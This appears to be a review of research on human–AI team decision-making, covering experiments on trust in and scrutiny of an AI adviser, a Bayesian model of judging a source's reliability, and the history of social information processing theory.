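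Bienefeld and others observed medical teams working with an AI in simulated clinical settings in 2023. Choi and colleagues report that teams in this study that drew more on information from the AI were better at generating creative hypotheses. Meske and colleagues describe the result as causal, saying that access to the AI's knowledge led members to share more suggestions and information. A correlation could equally arise because teams with plenty of ideas had more to ask the AI. Neither summary mentions teams with a person in the AI's place, so the study is evidence about how teams work with an AI, not about whether they treat it differently from a human teammate.

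### Who people think knows what

To combine their knowledge, team members need some idea of who knows what. Psychologists have used the term "transactive memory system" since the 1980s for the way people in a group rely on each other to remember different things. In the conference example, Ana doesn't need to know anything about acoustics if she knows that Ben does. The system works when members recognise each other's expertise, trust it and divide the work accordingly.

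Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work and asked them to compare it with human colleagues. The participants had a clear idea of what the AI was good at, and often turned to it before turning to a person. But they said they could not take its answers on trust, so they checked them. They often saw no need to check a colleague's answers, especially a senior colleague's. One participant explained that if her supervisor said something, it must be right.

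How much participants checked depended on where the content came from. They generally trusted the AI to polish text whose content they already knew to be correct, but were much more suspicious when it supplied facts that were new to them. This resembles the social validation explanation for what happened with the partial-knowledge AI, whose eight unshared facts were new to everyone else in the group. The interviews suggest that people notice when they can't confirm the AI's output from their own knowledge, and respond by checking it.

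The interviews can't show that participants would respond differently to a human. Participants compared a chatbot with colleagues and managers whose track records they knew, so familiarity and seniority may explain the contrast. They also described their own habits, and people may remember checking advice more often than they did. It would be fairer to compare the chatbot with an unfamiliar human consultant who is sometimes wrong and always sounds confident.

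The participants knew roughly what the AI could do, but it had no information about what they could do unless they told it, and it lost that information when they opened a new chat. It answered questions but rarely asked any, whereas a human colleague might come to them for their expertise. These interviews were about people using a chatbot on their own, but Alex was just as passive with its teams.

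Teams may also find it harder to judge how much an AI knows than how much a human teammate knows. If Chloe joins Ana and Ben, they can assume that her information sheet is about as long as theirs, but they can't tell whether a chatbot has one sheet or all of them. Zercher and colleagues told their teams only that Alex had relevant information. Some teams may have expected it to know everything and then lost confidence when it didn't, although nobody measured their expectations. Researchers could test this idea by telling teams exactly how many facts Alex had, or by telling them the same about a human in its place.

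Meske and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hopf and others which suggests that people are more likely to see an AI as a real team member when it performs well. The results for Alex do not fit this, because participants rated the full-knowledge and partial-knowledge AIs about the same as team members, even though the first had the correct answer and the second recommended a wrong candidate. However, both ratings were low, and the teams did not know which candidate was correct.

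### What choosing to ask for advice means

Zercher and colleagues interpret more frequent advice-seeking as part of a more critical attitude. That interpretation is doubtful, because people who can choose whether to consult an AI may do so often whether they rely on it or are suspicious of it. In the advertising experiment, people talked to the AI more and also let it do more of the work. Of the 14 people Meske and colleagues interviewed, 11 used AI daily or almost daily, although participants did not fully trust its answers.

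Optional advice also creates a selection problem, because the people who ask for it differ from those who don't. Suppose that 100 committees are choosing between the Mill and the Harbour. Forty are undecided, and 80 per cent of them would follow a chatbot's recommendation. The other 60 have mostly made up their minds, and only 30 per cent of them would follow it. If every committee receives the recommendation, 50 will follow it. If only the undecided committees ask, 32 of those 40 will follow it. The acceptance rate rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although the advice is no more persuasive.

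On this reasoning, a team that asks for advice should usually be more open to it than one that receives it unasked. Across conditions in the experiment with Alex, however, teams sought more advice from the partial-knowledge AI and also rejected its recommendation more often. That does not prove that asking was a sign of distrust. The recommendation was wrong and the humans had facts that contradicted it, so teams could have asked in good faith and then rejected the answer.

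The timing of the requests would be more informative than their number. Before its first request, a team had no recommendation from Alex to distrust, though it might already have doubted Alex's facts. Only a repeated request could express doubt about an earlier recommendation, so a coder could note from the films what happened just before each one.

Zercher and colleagues could also compare teams within the partial-knowledge condition. These teams all had the same kind of AI with the same facts, so the quality of its advice would vary much less. If advice-seeking is a sign of distrust, the teams that asked most often should also have questioned Alex most and been most likely to reject its recommendation, whereas if it is a sign of openness, they should have been more likely to accept it. This would be a direct test, though with only 22 teams the answer would be uncertain.

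### The comparisons side by side

Studies that compared the AI with a human in a similar role come first.

| Study | Comparison | What the researchers measured | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georganta and Ulfert (imaginary team) | Human newcomer with almost the same profile | Trust ratings and hypothetical choices | Lower perceived trustworthiness and affective trust for the AI; no clear difference in cognitive trust or choices |
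| Georganta and Ulfert (team experiments) | All-human teams | Trust ratings | Lower with an AI in two-member teams; no difference found in three-member teams |
| *Collaborating with AI Agents* | Human partner on the same task | Messages, edits and share of text | More messages, more task talk and more delegation with an AI |
| Choi and colleagues | Third human student | Language in team chat | More social language with an AI |
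| Meske and colleagues | Participants' accounts of human colleagues | Reported habits | More checking of the AI's answers |
| Yan and colleagues | All-human groups, but no human with the AI's persona | Psychological safety and discussion quality | Both worse with a contrarian AI; discussion better with a supportive one |
| Yan and Gurkan; Gurkan and Yan | Same chatbot introduced later | Information sharing and accuracy | Both better with an early chatbot |
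| Harris-Watson and colleagues | Other AI newcomers | Receptivity | Higher when the AI seemed warm and competent |
| Bienefeld and others | No human in the AI's role described | Use of the AI's information and new hypotheses | More use went with more hypotheses |

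## Why uncertainty about correctness leads to scrutiny

Someone who doesn't know whether an adviser is right has good reason to ask more questions and sometimes to refuse the advice. This applies to human advisers as well as chatbots, and to people working alone, so it does not depend on influence from teammates. Philosophers have set out the reasoning as a problem in probability, and psychologists have studied what makes people doubt a fact.

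### Judging a claim and its source together

*Bayesian Epistemology* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) models a listener who hears a claim from a source of unknown quality. The source is either reliable, meaning always right, or a randomiser, whose reports are unrelated to the truth. Few real sources answer at random, but the assumption represents a listener who has no idea what produces an unreliable source's reports.

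Let *h* be the probability the listener gives the claim beforehand, *r* the probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the chance that a randomiser would make this claim. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives two results:

new probability of the claim = *h*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) ÷ (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

new probability that the source is reliable = *hr* ÷ (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

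A single report therefore changes the listener's beliefs about both the claim and its source. The claim becomes more probable as long as the source has some chance of being reliable. The source looks more reliable only if *h* is greater than *a*. If the listener thought the claim was less likely to be true than a source guessing at random would be to make it, hearing it lowers their trust in the source.

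A later model by the philosopher Erik Olsson also allows for sources that are systematically wrong. A listener who strongly suspects that a source is like this should treat its recommendation as evidence against the recommended option. The partial-knowledge AI always recommended a wrong candidate, but the facts it held were true, so no single reliability figure could describe both its recommendations and its facts.

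### A worked example

Suppose a team is choosing between four candidates. It gives Beta a 0.6 chance of being the best, Gamma and Delta 0.15 each, and Alpha 0.1. An adviser then recommends Alpha. A reliable adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other three candidates. An unreliable adviser picks at random.

If the team thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the adviser is reliable, the chance that it recommends Alpha when Alpha is the best is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575. When somebody else is the best, the chance is 0.5 × 0.033 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.142. Multiplying these figures by the team's starting beliefs and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives Alpha a 0.31 probability of being the best and Beta 0.46. The advice has roughly tripled Alpha's probability, but the team should still reject it because Beta is more likely to be the best.

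The team should also trust the adviser less. Given the team's beliefs, a reliable adviser would recommend Alpha only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for one choosing at random. The chance that the adviser is reliable therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.32. If the adviser had recommended Beta, that chance would have risen to 0.69.

Now suppose the team starts with a 0.7 chance that the adviser is reliable. Alpha rises to 0.44 and Beta falls to 0.37, so the team should accept the advice, even though the chance that the adviser is reliable falls to 0.53. A team can therefore reasonably follow a recommendation and trust the adviser less for having made it. The team should switch from Beta to Alpha when the starting chance is above about 0.64, so two teams with the same facts and slightly different opinions of the adviser can make opposite decisions.

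### The value of checking

Suppose the team that started at 0.5 can ask a question that reveals whether the adviser is reliable. There is a 0.32 chance that it is, in which case the team should choose Alpha and will be right 75 per cent of the time. Otherwise the team should ignore the advice and choose Beta, which is right 60 per cent of the time. Asking therefore raises the team's overall chance of choosing correctly from 0.46 to 0.32 × 0.75 + 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.65.

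The table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs about the adviser.

| Chance of reliability at the start | After hearing "Alpha" | Best choice without checking | Chance of being correct without checking | Chance of being correct after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | Beta | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | Beta | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | Alpha | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | Alpha | 0.63 | 0.72 |
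| 1 | 1 | Alpha | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Questioning an adviser adds nothing if the team is already certain that the adviser is reliable or certain that it is guessing. It is most valuable near the point where the team would switch candidates, because that is where the answer matters most to the choice. Questioning is therefore a sign of uncertainty more than of distrust, and a team about to accept advice can have as much reason to question it as one about to reject it.

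Doubt about an adviser's reliability makes a first request for advice less worthwhile. Without advice, the team can choose Beta and be right 60 per cent of the time. One recommendation raises this to 90 per cent if the adviser is certain to be reliable, to 70.5 per cent if the chance of reliability is 0.7, and to only 60.25 per cent if it is 0.5. This pattern fits the finding in *Advice from artificial intelligence* that people seek more advice from advisers they trust.

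Asking the adviser becomes worthwhile if the team can also question it and find out whether it is reliable. When the adviser has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, doing both raises the chance of a correct choice to 75 per cent, whereas asking alone is hardly worth the trouble.

Doubt can also be a reason to ask for a recommendation again. Suppose a reliable adviser would repeat its answer and a random one would pick again at random. If the team that started at 0.5 hears "Alpha" twice, the chance that the adviser is reliable recovers from 0.32 to 0.66, and Alpha becomes more likely than Beta to be right. If the second answer is different, the team knows the adviser is guessing. Asking twice raises the team's chance of being right from 46 to 56 per cent. This test would have worked poorly on Alex, because the researchers had set it to give predictable answers, and a chatbot can repeat a mistake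 as consistently as a correct answer.

Madsen and others tested the prediction from Bovens and Hartmann's model that trust can fall and then recover, and found a similar pattern in people's judgements. Participants judged a source less reliable after it supported an unlikely claim, and more reliable as further reports agreed. Their trust fell again when they learned that the sources had been taught the same school of thought. Agreement between two humans and a chatbot should likewise count for less when all three rely on the same facts.

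In the model, doubt alone can therefore produce all three behaviours, but real teams may not calculate in this way or notice when a question would be worth asking.

### Facts that nobody can confirm

Real teams can rarely settle whether an adviser is reliable by asking it a single question. They can compare its advice with what they already know and look to each other for confirmation. Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008), in *Social validation in group decision making*, ran three experiments on how much such confirmation matters.

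In the experiment, 231 students received some facts about two candidates for a teaching job and said which one they preferred. The students then read a transcript of an invented discussion in which they were one of the speakers. Every transcript contained the same facts in the same order, but the other speakers either said they had a fact too or said it was new to them. Afterwards, the students rated each fact's accuracy and relevance from 0 to 10. The table shows the average ratings for facts that went against the student's preference.

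| Facts against the student's preference | Others confirmed them | Nobody confirmed them |
|---|---|---|
| New to the student | 6.99 | 5.44 |
| Already known to the student | 6.80 | 6.06 |

Confirmation made no significant difference to how students rated facts that supported their preference. They seem to have accepted these facts without needing anyone to confirm them.

The ratings affected decisions. In an experiment with 163 students, each page of the transcript contained three new facts against the reader's first choice and one new fact for it. Students changed their choice after an average of 2.0 pages when other speakers confirmed the new opposing facts, and after 2.7 pages when no other speaker confirmed them. Half the students rated each fact as they read. The ratings they gave before changing their minds statistically accounted for most of the effect of confirmation, so the low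 ratings were not just excuses for a decision they had already made.

In the remaining experiment, 80 people each held a face-to-face discussion with two of the researchers' assistants, who posed as participants. By the end, everyone had heard enough to see that their first choice was wrong. When the assistants confirmed the opposing facts, 79 per cent of participants changed their choice, compared with 50 per cent when they did not. In the condition most like a hidden profile, where the assistants confirmed only facts that supported the participant's preference, 42 per cent chose correctly. Each condition had only about 19 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but all three experiments found an effect in the same direction.

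Mojzisch, Grouneva and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Biased evaluation of information during discussion*, separately varied three influences that often occur together. Readers judged a fact to be of higher quality if it supported their preference, if other speakers confirmed it, or if they already knew it.

In the partial-knowledge condition, Alex's eight unshared facts were at a disadvantage on at least two of these counts, because they were new to both humans and neither could confirm them. For a member who favoured Beta, two good facts about Gamma and two bad ones about Beta also went against that preference. The 2008 results suggest that the lack of confirmation would count most against these four, which were the most likely to change that member's mind.

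For an individual member, though, the full-knowledge AI produced more unfamiliar facts. Each human had read 24 of its 40 facts, so 16 (40 per cent) were new to them. With the partial-knowledge AI, 8 of 24 (33 per cent) were new. Unfamiliarity alone would therefore predict slightly more doubt about the full-knowledge AI. But the full-knowledge AI had an advantage, because each of those 16 facts had been read by a teammate who could say so.

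Teammates may not have said so, however. The assistants in the 2008 experiment responded to every fact with a clear yes or no. Mojzisch and colleagues point out that in an ordinary discussion, someone might say that they don't remember a fact but have probably just forgotten it. Such answers were likely in the teams working with Alex, whose members had forgotten much of what they read.

### Facts that contradict a preference

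People also judge facts by whether they fit what they already believe. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt asked participants to rate the importance, credibility and direction of each fact in a discussion transcript. Participants rated facts that supported their first preference more favourably than opposing facts, and this bias statistically accounted for their tendency to keep a wrong first choice.

Their design left some doubt about the cause. The speakers in the transcript confirmed every shared fact, and most shared facts in a hidden profile support the wrong candidate, so participants could have been responding to the confirmation. Faulmüller and colleagues later found that people kept their first choice just as often when the confirmed facts supported a different candidate, so confirmation cannot be the whole explanation.

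Faulmüller and colleagues also describe how people could rate opposing facts lower without being defensive. When a new fact clashes with an existing belief, people may take this as a sign that one of them is false and examine the fact more closely. They then find more weaknesses in it, so opposing facts seem worse on average than facts they did not examine. This would be scrutiny in the strict sense of effort spent on checking. But these experiments measured ratings and choices, not effort, and people can give a fact a low rating without examining it. Mojzisch and colleagues suggest a way to test the explanation. If people examine opposing facts more closely, they should also remember better which of those facts someone confirmed.

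A surprising claim can make people doubt its source as well as the claim itself. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people spontaneously revise how reliable they think a source is based on how expected its claim is. Under Bovens and Hartmann's model, people should do this, so judging surprising advice more harshly isn't necessarily a bias. But in a hidden profile, members' expectations come from a misleading sample of the facts, so they can reason correctly and still doubt the source that could correct them.

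Disagreement with members' preferences cannot by itself explain why teams questioned the partial-knowledge AI more. The full-knowledge AI recommended Gamma, whom only a minority had preferred. The partial-knowledge AI recommended one of the candidates most people had initially favoured, so Zercher and colleagues had expected it to reinforce the humans' early preferences. If a clash with preferences were the main cause of questioning, teams should have questioned the full-knowledge AI more. However, the partial-knowledge AI may often have picked one weak candidate when the humans favoured another.

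Other people's preferences also affect how strictly someone judges a fact. In *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation* (Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011), 120 students chose between two candidates and then read three further information sheets, supposedly from the other people in the room. Before they read the sheets, the researchers used invented feedback to tell some students that two of those three people agreed with them and others that all three disagreed. The rest learned nothing about the others' preferences. Students who believed they were in the majority showed more bias against unshared facts that opposed their choice, and were less likely to find the better candidate.

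Rothmund and colleagues also told half the students that one candidate was demonstrably better and the other half that the choice was a matter of judgement. Believing that a correct answer existed reduced the bias, but only among students who did not know what the others preferred. The teams working with Alex knew that one candidate was best, but their members could also tell each other whom they favoured. Telling a team that there is a right answer may therefore do little to reduce the bias once its members have announced their preferences.

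### When uncertainty does not lead to scrutiny

Uncertainty about an adviser leads to checking only if people would choose differently on learning that the advice was unreliable. Suppose the team gives each candidate a 0.25 chance of being the best. An adviser with a 0.5 chance of being reliable recommends Alpha, which raises Alpha's chance to 0.575. If the team discovered that the adviser was guessing, Alpha would still be as good a choice as any other. Checking could not improve the decision, so the team should accept the advice.

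The quiz players studied by Gor and colleagues behaved similarly, nearly always adopting an AI's answer when they had no confident answer of their own. People therefore tend to defer when they doubt their own knowledge and to scrutinize advice when they doubt the adviser. A study that measures only how uncertain people feel can't distinguish these two kinds of doubt.

People may also decide that checking isn't worth the effort. In the worked example, when the adviser started with a 0.2 chance of being reliable, a perfect check improved the team's chances by only about six percentage points. Zercher and colleagues offered the teams choosing a pilot a bonus of €3 per member for a correct decision, so even the 19-point gain at a starting reliability of 0.5 would have been worth only 57 cents to each member. A team that found the conversation with Alex tiresome could reasonably have stopped and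 gone with its own favourite. The researchers would have recorded a rejection even though the team had scrutinised very little.

Poor checks can also make scrutiny pointless. In the earlier example, the team has heard "Alpha" and now gives the adviser a 0.32 chance of being reliable, so it asks for an explanation. If a reliable adviser always gives a convincing explanation and an unreliable one does so 80 per cent of the time, a convincing explanation raises the chance of reliability only to 0.375, and Beta remains the better choice. The team would therefore choose Beta whatever explanation it heard.

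### AI advisers and human strangers

That last case is a particular problem with generative AI. Zercher and colleagues note that its false statements often sound highly plausible and coherent, and that people usually cannot see how it reached a conclusion. A nervous or poorly prepared person might reveal a mistake by hesitating. A fluent chatbot gives fewer such signs, so asking it to justify its answer is a weaker test than checking its facts against an independent record. This is a difference of degree, since a confident person can also bluff.

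People may also be unsure how much a chatbot knows. Zercher and colleagues deliberately left their teams to guess, because people using AI at work often have to. They had told participants that the humans' profiles were reliable and differed from one another, so members knew why a human teammate might have an unfamiliar fact and that they could trust it. They had no such assurances about Alex, and could reasonably wonder whether an unfamiliar fact from it was a mistake. A human stranger introduced just as vaguely might have raised the same suspicion.

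The 2008 experiments suggest that people treat human strangers in a similar way. Human assistants posed as participants, and the instructions said that each member might know things the others did not. Participants still gave less weight to opposing facts that nobody confirmed, so this kind of doubt does not require an AI. Because the experiments had no AI condition, they cannot show whether people would doubt a chatbot more.

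People may still judge AI and human advisers differently. According to *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people judge both by their apparent reliability and expertise, but may also judge an AI by its transparency or handling of private data. The review also cites the argument that an AI cannot bear moral responsibility, which people may consider when deciding whether to trust a human. In the model, these considerations change the starting estimate of reliability. Algorithm aversion would also make that estimate fall more steeply after a mistake.

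An AI may also be easier to question than a person. Asking a stranger to justify every statement could seem rude, whereas typing another question to a chatbot takes a few seconds and offends nobody. People might therefore question an AI more even if they considered both equally reliable. Researchers could test this by asking team members to estimate an adviser's reliability before and after each recommendation. If people question an AI more only because they think it is less reliable, those who give a chatbot and a human stranger the same estimate should question them equally often.

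## What social information processing theory says and how it has fared

Social information processing theory is about how other people influence a person's attitudes, whereas someone who is unsure about an adviser has reason to check its advice even when alone. Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer proposed the theory in *A social information processing approach to job attitudes and task design* (1978) to explain why people like or dislike their jobs. Decades later, Zercher and colleagues suggested that it might also explain reactions to a chatbot's advice. Salancik and Pfeffer argued that people construct their opinions of their work from what others think and what they themselves have done, rather than holding a finished opinion.

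### Needs, job features and social information

Salancik and Pfeffer argued against two kinds of theory. Need-satisfaction theories hold that people bring stable needs to work and are content when the job meets them. Expectancy theories hold that people work out what their effort is likely to lead to and how much they want it. Salancik and Pfeffer gave more weight to people's surroundings and past choices than to fixed traits or rational calculation.

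Their theory also challenged the most popular way of studying jobs in the 1970s. Richard Hackman, Edward Lawler and Greg Oldham had described jobs by five features: variety (the range of skills a job uses), identity (whether workers complete a whole piece of work), significance (how much the work matters to others), autonomy (how much freedom workers have) and feedback (whether workers can see how well they are doing). On this view, workers notice and respond to these features, so a manager who wants more satisfied staff should redesign their jobs.

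People who know the same job often describe it differently. Thomas and Griffin (1983), in *The Social Information Processing Model of Task Design*, cite a median correlation of 0.51 between workers' and supervisors' ratings of job features, so the two sets of ratings shared only about a quarter of their variation. Careless answers could explain some of the disagreement. If Salancik and Pfeffer are right, workers and supervisors may also disagree because they hear different opinions of the job.

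### How colleagues shape an opinion

Pfeffer later summarized the influence of other people in four premises. Other people show a worker which features of a job to notice, how much each feature matters and what they themselves think of it. They may also give their opinion of the whole job.

Suppose Ana joins the claims department of an insurance company and doesn't yet know what to make of it. Over lunch, her colleagues keep discussing whether they can choose which claims to handle, but never how varied the claims are, so Ana starts to think about the job in terms of choice. They also tell her that choice matters more than pay, which affects how she weighs the two. Then they complain that managers allocate nearly every claim, so she concludes that the job offers little of the choice she has learned to value. Finally, Ben, a colleague, says it is a dreadful place to work but doesn't say why,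 so Ana finds her own reasons, perhaps by remembering how noisy the office is.

Ana also draws on her own behaviour. If she has stayed late most evenings, she may infer that she likes the work. That inference depends on commitment, meaning how strongly she is tied to what she did. She is more likely to make it if she volunteered for the overtime in front of her colleagues than if her manager ordered it. Her opinion also depends on salience, meaning which information is prominent when she forms it. She may answer a questionnaire more gloomily just after Ben's complaint than after a quiet morning. Salancik and Pfeffer add that people want reasons for their actions that others will accept. Ana may tell her friends that she stays late because the claims are interesting, and come to believe it.

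Ana's colleagues give her reasons to dislike the job, while her own behaviour suggests that she likes it. The four premises do not determine which will affect her opinion more. Thomas and Griffin point out that little was known about how workers handle conflicting information, or about how its influence changes over time. Without rules for when each influence prevails, a supporter of the theory could explain almost any opinion afterwards by picking the influence that matches it.

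### The first ten studies

In most early tests, experimenters gave students a clerical task, often in either a dull or a more interesting version, and arranged for them to hear or read that the task was good or bad. The students then rated it. The experimenters wanted to know whether social cues, which are remarks or reactions that show how another person judges something, changed the ratings of an identical task.

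Thomas and Griffin reviewed ten studies: seven laboratory experiments, two workplace surveys and one workplace experiment. They pooled the results for each job feature by converting every study's p-value into a *Z* score, which is higher when chance is a less likely explanation. For *N* studies, the standard formula is

pooled *Z* = (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ) ÷ √*N*.

Social cues significantly affected seven of nine measures of how people perceived the task. Real differences in the task affected only four.

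These figures make the evidence look broader than it was. The nine measures came from two questionnaires that asked about mostly the same things, so they covered only five distinct features. Cues affected perceived variety, autonomy and significance on every questionnaire that included those features. The cues affected perceived identity and feedback on one questionnaire but not clearly on the other.

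Seven against four also does not show that colleagues' opinions matter more than the job, because the pooling method tests whether an effect exists, not how large it is. For example, six studies that each found a weak result in the same direction, with a one-sided p-value of 0.10, would give a pooled p-value below 0.001. Every experiment that varied both the task and the cues found that both had an effect. Thomas and Griffin concluded that none of the ten studies refuted the older view of jobs and that most supported a mixture of that view and social information processing theory.

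Cues affected behaviour less consistently than they affected opinions. In one experiment, people got more work done when they heard positive cues, but two other experiments found no effect on performance.

Results from workplaces were also weaker than those from laboratories. One possible reason is that employees know their jobs, whereas a student new to a task has little to go on except other people's remarks. Shaw and Weekley found some support for this in 1981, when cues changed perceptions of a task less if it resembled one the participants had done before. White and Mitchell, who ran one of the early experiments, gave a reason to expect stronger effects at work, because a stranger's comment in a short session should carry less weight than a daily coworker's opinion. Thomas and Griffin thought the evidence could not yet settle the matter.

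### An experiment with more realistic cues

Later the same year, Griffin, Bateman and Skivington (1983) argued in *Social Cues As Information Sources* that the early experiments had made social influence look stronger than it was. White and Mitchell's participants heard 12 remarks about the task in 90 minutes from a co-worker who was secretly working for the researchers. Weiss and Shaw's participants heard four in ten minutes. O'Reilly and Caldwell's participants finished the task, then read handwritten opinions supposedly left by earlier participants immediately before rating it, and might have guessed what the researchers wanted and rated the task accordingly. The cues in all these experiments also agreed with one another, while colleagues' opinions often differ.

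Griffin and colleagues reused White and Mitchell's task with 86 business students. Some students copied share prices for assigned stocks, while others chose their own stocks, calculated the weekly changes and drew graphs. Each student worked for about 45 minutes alongside a supervisor and a co-worker, who were in effect actors and had trained for several hours. Both gave an opinion of the task at the start and again during a break, sometimes agreeing and sometimes contradicting each other.

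The students clearly noticed these opinions, because they could report afterwards how the supervisor and the co-worker felt about the job. But the opinions had little effect on the students' own opinions. The researchers tested each of 12 ratings for seven effects (the task, the two sources of cues and their combinations), and 76 of the 84 tests were not significant.

About four of the 84 would have been significant by chance, so the eight that remain are weak evidence of an effect. All eight concerned satisfaction rather than how students described the task. Some made sense. For example, students whose supervisor had praised the work were more satisfied overall. In one, though, praise from the co-worker lowered satisfaction with external rewards, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

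The null result has a weakness that also affects the rival theory. The researchers designed the more interesting version of the task to be more varied and autonomous than the dull one, but the students who did it did not rate it significantly higher on either quality. An experiment that missed this difference might also have missed the influence of other people. With about 43 students on each side of a comparison, it had a good chance of detecting only effects of roughly 0.6 standard deviations or more. The result is therefore better evidence against a large effect of occasional remarks than against any effect at all.

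Griffin and colleagues then ran two smaller experiments, each with 40 students, to see whether more frequent remarks would work. Students heard either two or eight remarks, all positive or all negative. The remarks came from the supervisor in one experiment and from both people in the other. Again, few effects were significant. When the two sources agreed, positive remarks raised overall satisfaction, but increasing the number of remarks had no consistent effect.

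The researchers also counted the significant effects of cues in every laboratory experiment they knew of, including their own.

| How participants received the cues | Significant effects on descriptions of the task | Significant effects on feelings about it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken by someone in the room | 8 of 31 | 10 of 21 |
| Written, recorded or otherwise indirect | 8 of 13 | 3 of 3 |
| All | 16 of 44 (36%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |

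Colleagues' remarks thus seem to change how people feel about a job more readily than how they describe it. The count gives small and large experiments equal weight, and 18 of the 31 tests in the first cell came from Griffin and colleagues' own experiments. Still, indirect cues had the higher success rate, and they include the written opinions participants read just before rating the task, where a wish to please the researchers is most likely.

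Griffin and colleagues' most damaging point was that researchers had never told participants in a laboratory experiment how much one job feature mattered compared with another. Nearly all the experiments had also measured perceptions with ready-made questionnaires, which list the features in advance and so cannot show whether colleagues had taught someone to notice a different one. Such a questionnaire would record that Ana thinks her job offers little choice, but not that she had begun to care about this because of lunchtime conversation. The evidence therefore concerned only how others judge a job's features and the job as a whole, and the more original half of the theory had hardly been tested.

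### Later verdicts

A larger experiment gave the theory partial support. In *Objective and Social Factors as Determinants of Task Perceptions and Responses*, Griffin, Bateman and colleagues (1984) had 200 students process applications for a business degree in two 45-minute sessions. In one version of the task, students read essays and references and recommended whom to admit, while in the other they only copied information onto a coding sheet. Some students switched versions between sessions, and for some of them the cues changed too.

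All the predictions based on the task held. Most of those based on cues held too, but some were weak or failed, and a model that combined the two did best. In one comparison, positive cues improved opinions of the interesting version of the task but not of the dull one. Before starting, students read a job description that praised or criticised the task and a list of comments from invented predecessors, and then heard the experimenter agree. This is close to the heavy-handed approach that Griffin had criticised a year earlier, so the experiment shows what cues can do when they are strong and unanimous.

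Experiments in workplaces reached opposite conclusions. In a 1983 field experiment that the same paper summarises, Griffin trained factory supervisors to speak positively to their staff about their jobs. These remarks changed workers' perceptions and satisfaction as much as real changes to the jobs did, although only the real changes clearly affected productivity. The workers already knew their jobs, which counts against the idea that familiarity always protects people from influence. But the trained supervisors may also have treated workers better in other ways, and the workers could have been responding to that.

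Jex and Spector (1989), in *The Generalizability of Social Information Processing to Organizational Settings*, took a manipulation that had worked in the laboratory and tried it on 58 employees in one workplace study and 72 clerical workers in another. It did not change their attitudes to their jobs or their perceptions of them. Samples this small could miss a modest effect, but the contrast with the laboratory supports Griffin and colleagues' suspicion that earlier experimenters had created unusually favourable conditions.

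Researchers have since asked who is most open to influence. Thomas and Griffin had already reported that people with low self-esteem responded more to cues. *Attitude involvement* uses the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, to predict that people who care about a question will examine what others tell them and judge the task by its real features, while people who care less will accept the cue. If that is right, scrutiny limits social influence. Salancik and Pfeffer's premises concern what people take from their colleagues and do not by themselves predict that anyone will check it.

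Researchers still use the theory despite its mixed record. *A Social Information Processing Perspective of Coworker Influence on a Focal Employee*, for example, reports two field studies in Hong Kong that supported its predictions about how one colleague affects another's performance. Those predictions also drew on theories of learning, social exchange and workplace roles, so their success cannot be credited to social information processing alone. The evidence that colleagues influence one another at work is stronger than the evidence for the theory's specific account of how they do it.

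### The extension to communication technology

In 1987 Janet Fulk and colleagues applied the theory to how people choose between media such as email, telephone and face-to-face meetings. The usual assumption then was that each medium has fixed strengths and that sensible people match the medium to the message. The best-known version, Richard Daft and Robert Lengel's media richness theory, ranks media by how much they can convey, so a meeting suits a delicate conversation and a memo suits a routine notice.

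Fulk and colleagues argued that people also learn from their coworkers what a medium is good for. If everyone in Ana's department considers it rude to send bad news by email, she will probably come to see email as unsuitable for bad news. Another department with the same software may consider it acceptable. In this account, what coworkers say about a medium and how they use it affect both her opinion of it and her own use, along with the medium's features and her own experience.

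Early tests found only small effects. Rice, Grant and colleagues (1990), in *Individual and network influences on the adoption and perceived outcomes*, surveyed a small government office just before it introduced electronic messaging and again nine months later. They found slight support for social information processing and strong support for a critical mass effect, in which people adopted the system when enough others were using it.

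Rice and Aydin (1991), in *Attitudes towards new organizational technology*, compared staff members' attitudes to a new health information system with the attitudes of the people around them. Colleagues' actual attitudes had only a small effect, which came from the people staff communicated with and those in the same work unit. Sitting near somebody made no difference. Staff members' estimates of what others in general thought were not convincingly related to what specific colleagues thought. This makes the theory harder to test, because a person can be influenced by an opinion that they wrongly attribute to their colleagues. Asking people what their colleagues think may give a different answer about social influence than asking the colleagues themselves.

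In 1993, Fulk reported a stronger result: the best predictor of how much a person used email was how much their work group used it, especially among people who felt attached to the group. Fulk took this as evidence that groups pass on norms. Kraut, Rice and colleagues (1998), in *Varieties of Social Influence*, offer a simpler explanation, that email is more useful when people can reach their coworkers by it. Ana may start using email because Ben and Chloe do, even if she doesn't care what they think of it.

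Kraut and colleagues looked for both influences in a natural experiment. A research company gave its staff two rival video telephone systems, Cruiser and MTS, and tracked their use for 18 months. The systems had nearly the same features and ran on the same equipment, but a caller on one could not reach someone who used only the other. Both began with about 18 active users. Cruiser grew to about 80, while MTS had none by the end. Since the same staff could use either system, neither their personalities nor the technology's general usefulness can explain why one survived.

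A statistical model based on when people had access, their backgrounds and the kind of work they did explained 37 per cent of the variation in Cruiser use. Adding the number of people using each system in the previous two weeks raised this to 51 per cent. Use within a person's own work group had a further influence.

These figures show that people followed others, but not why. Each new Cruiser user gave everyone another person to call and also set an example. Kraut and colleagues also drew on interviews and concluded that both usefulness and norms mattered, though they could not fully separate the two. Cruiser's developers had done more to advertise their system and support its users, which may have helped it pull ahead. A program that people use alone, such as a spellchecker, would test Fulk's idea more cleanly, because it works about as well whether or not anyone else has it.

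### Two unrelated theories with the same name

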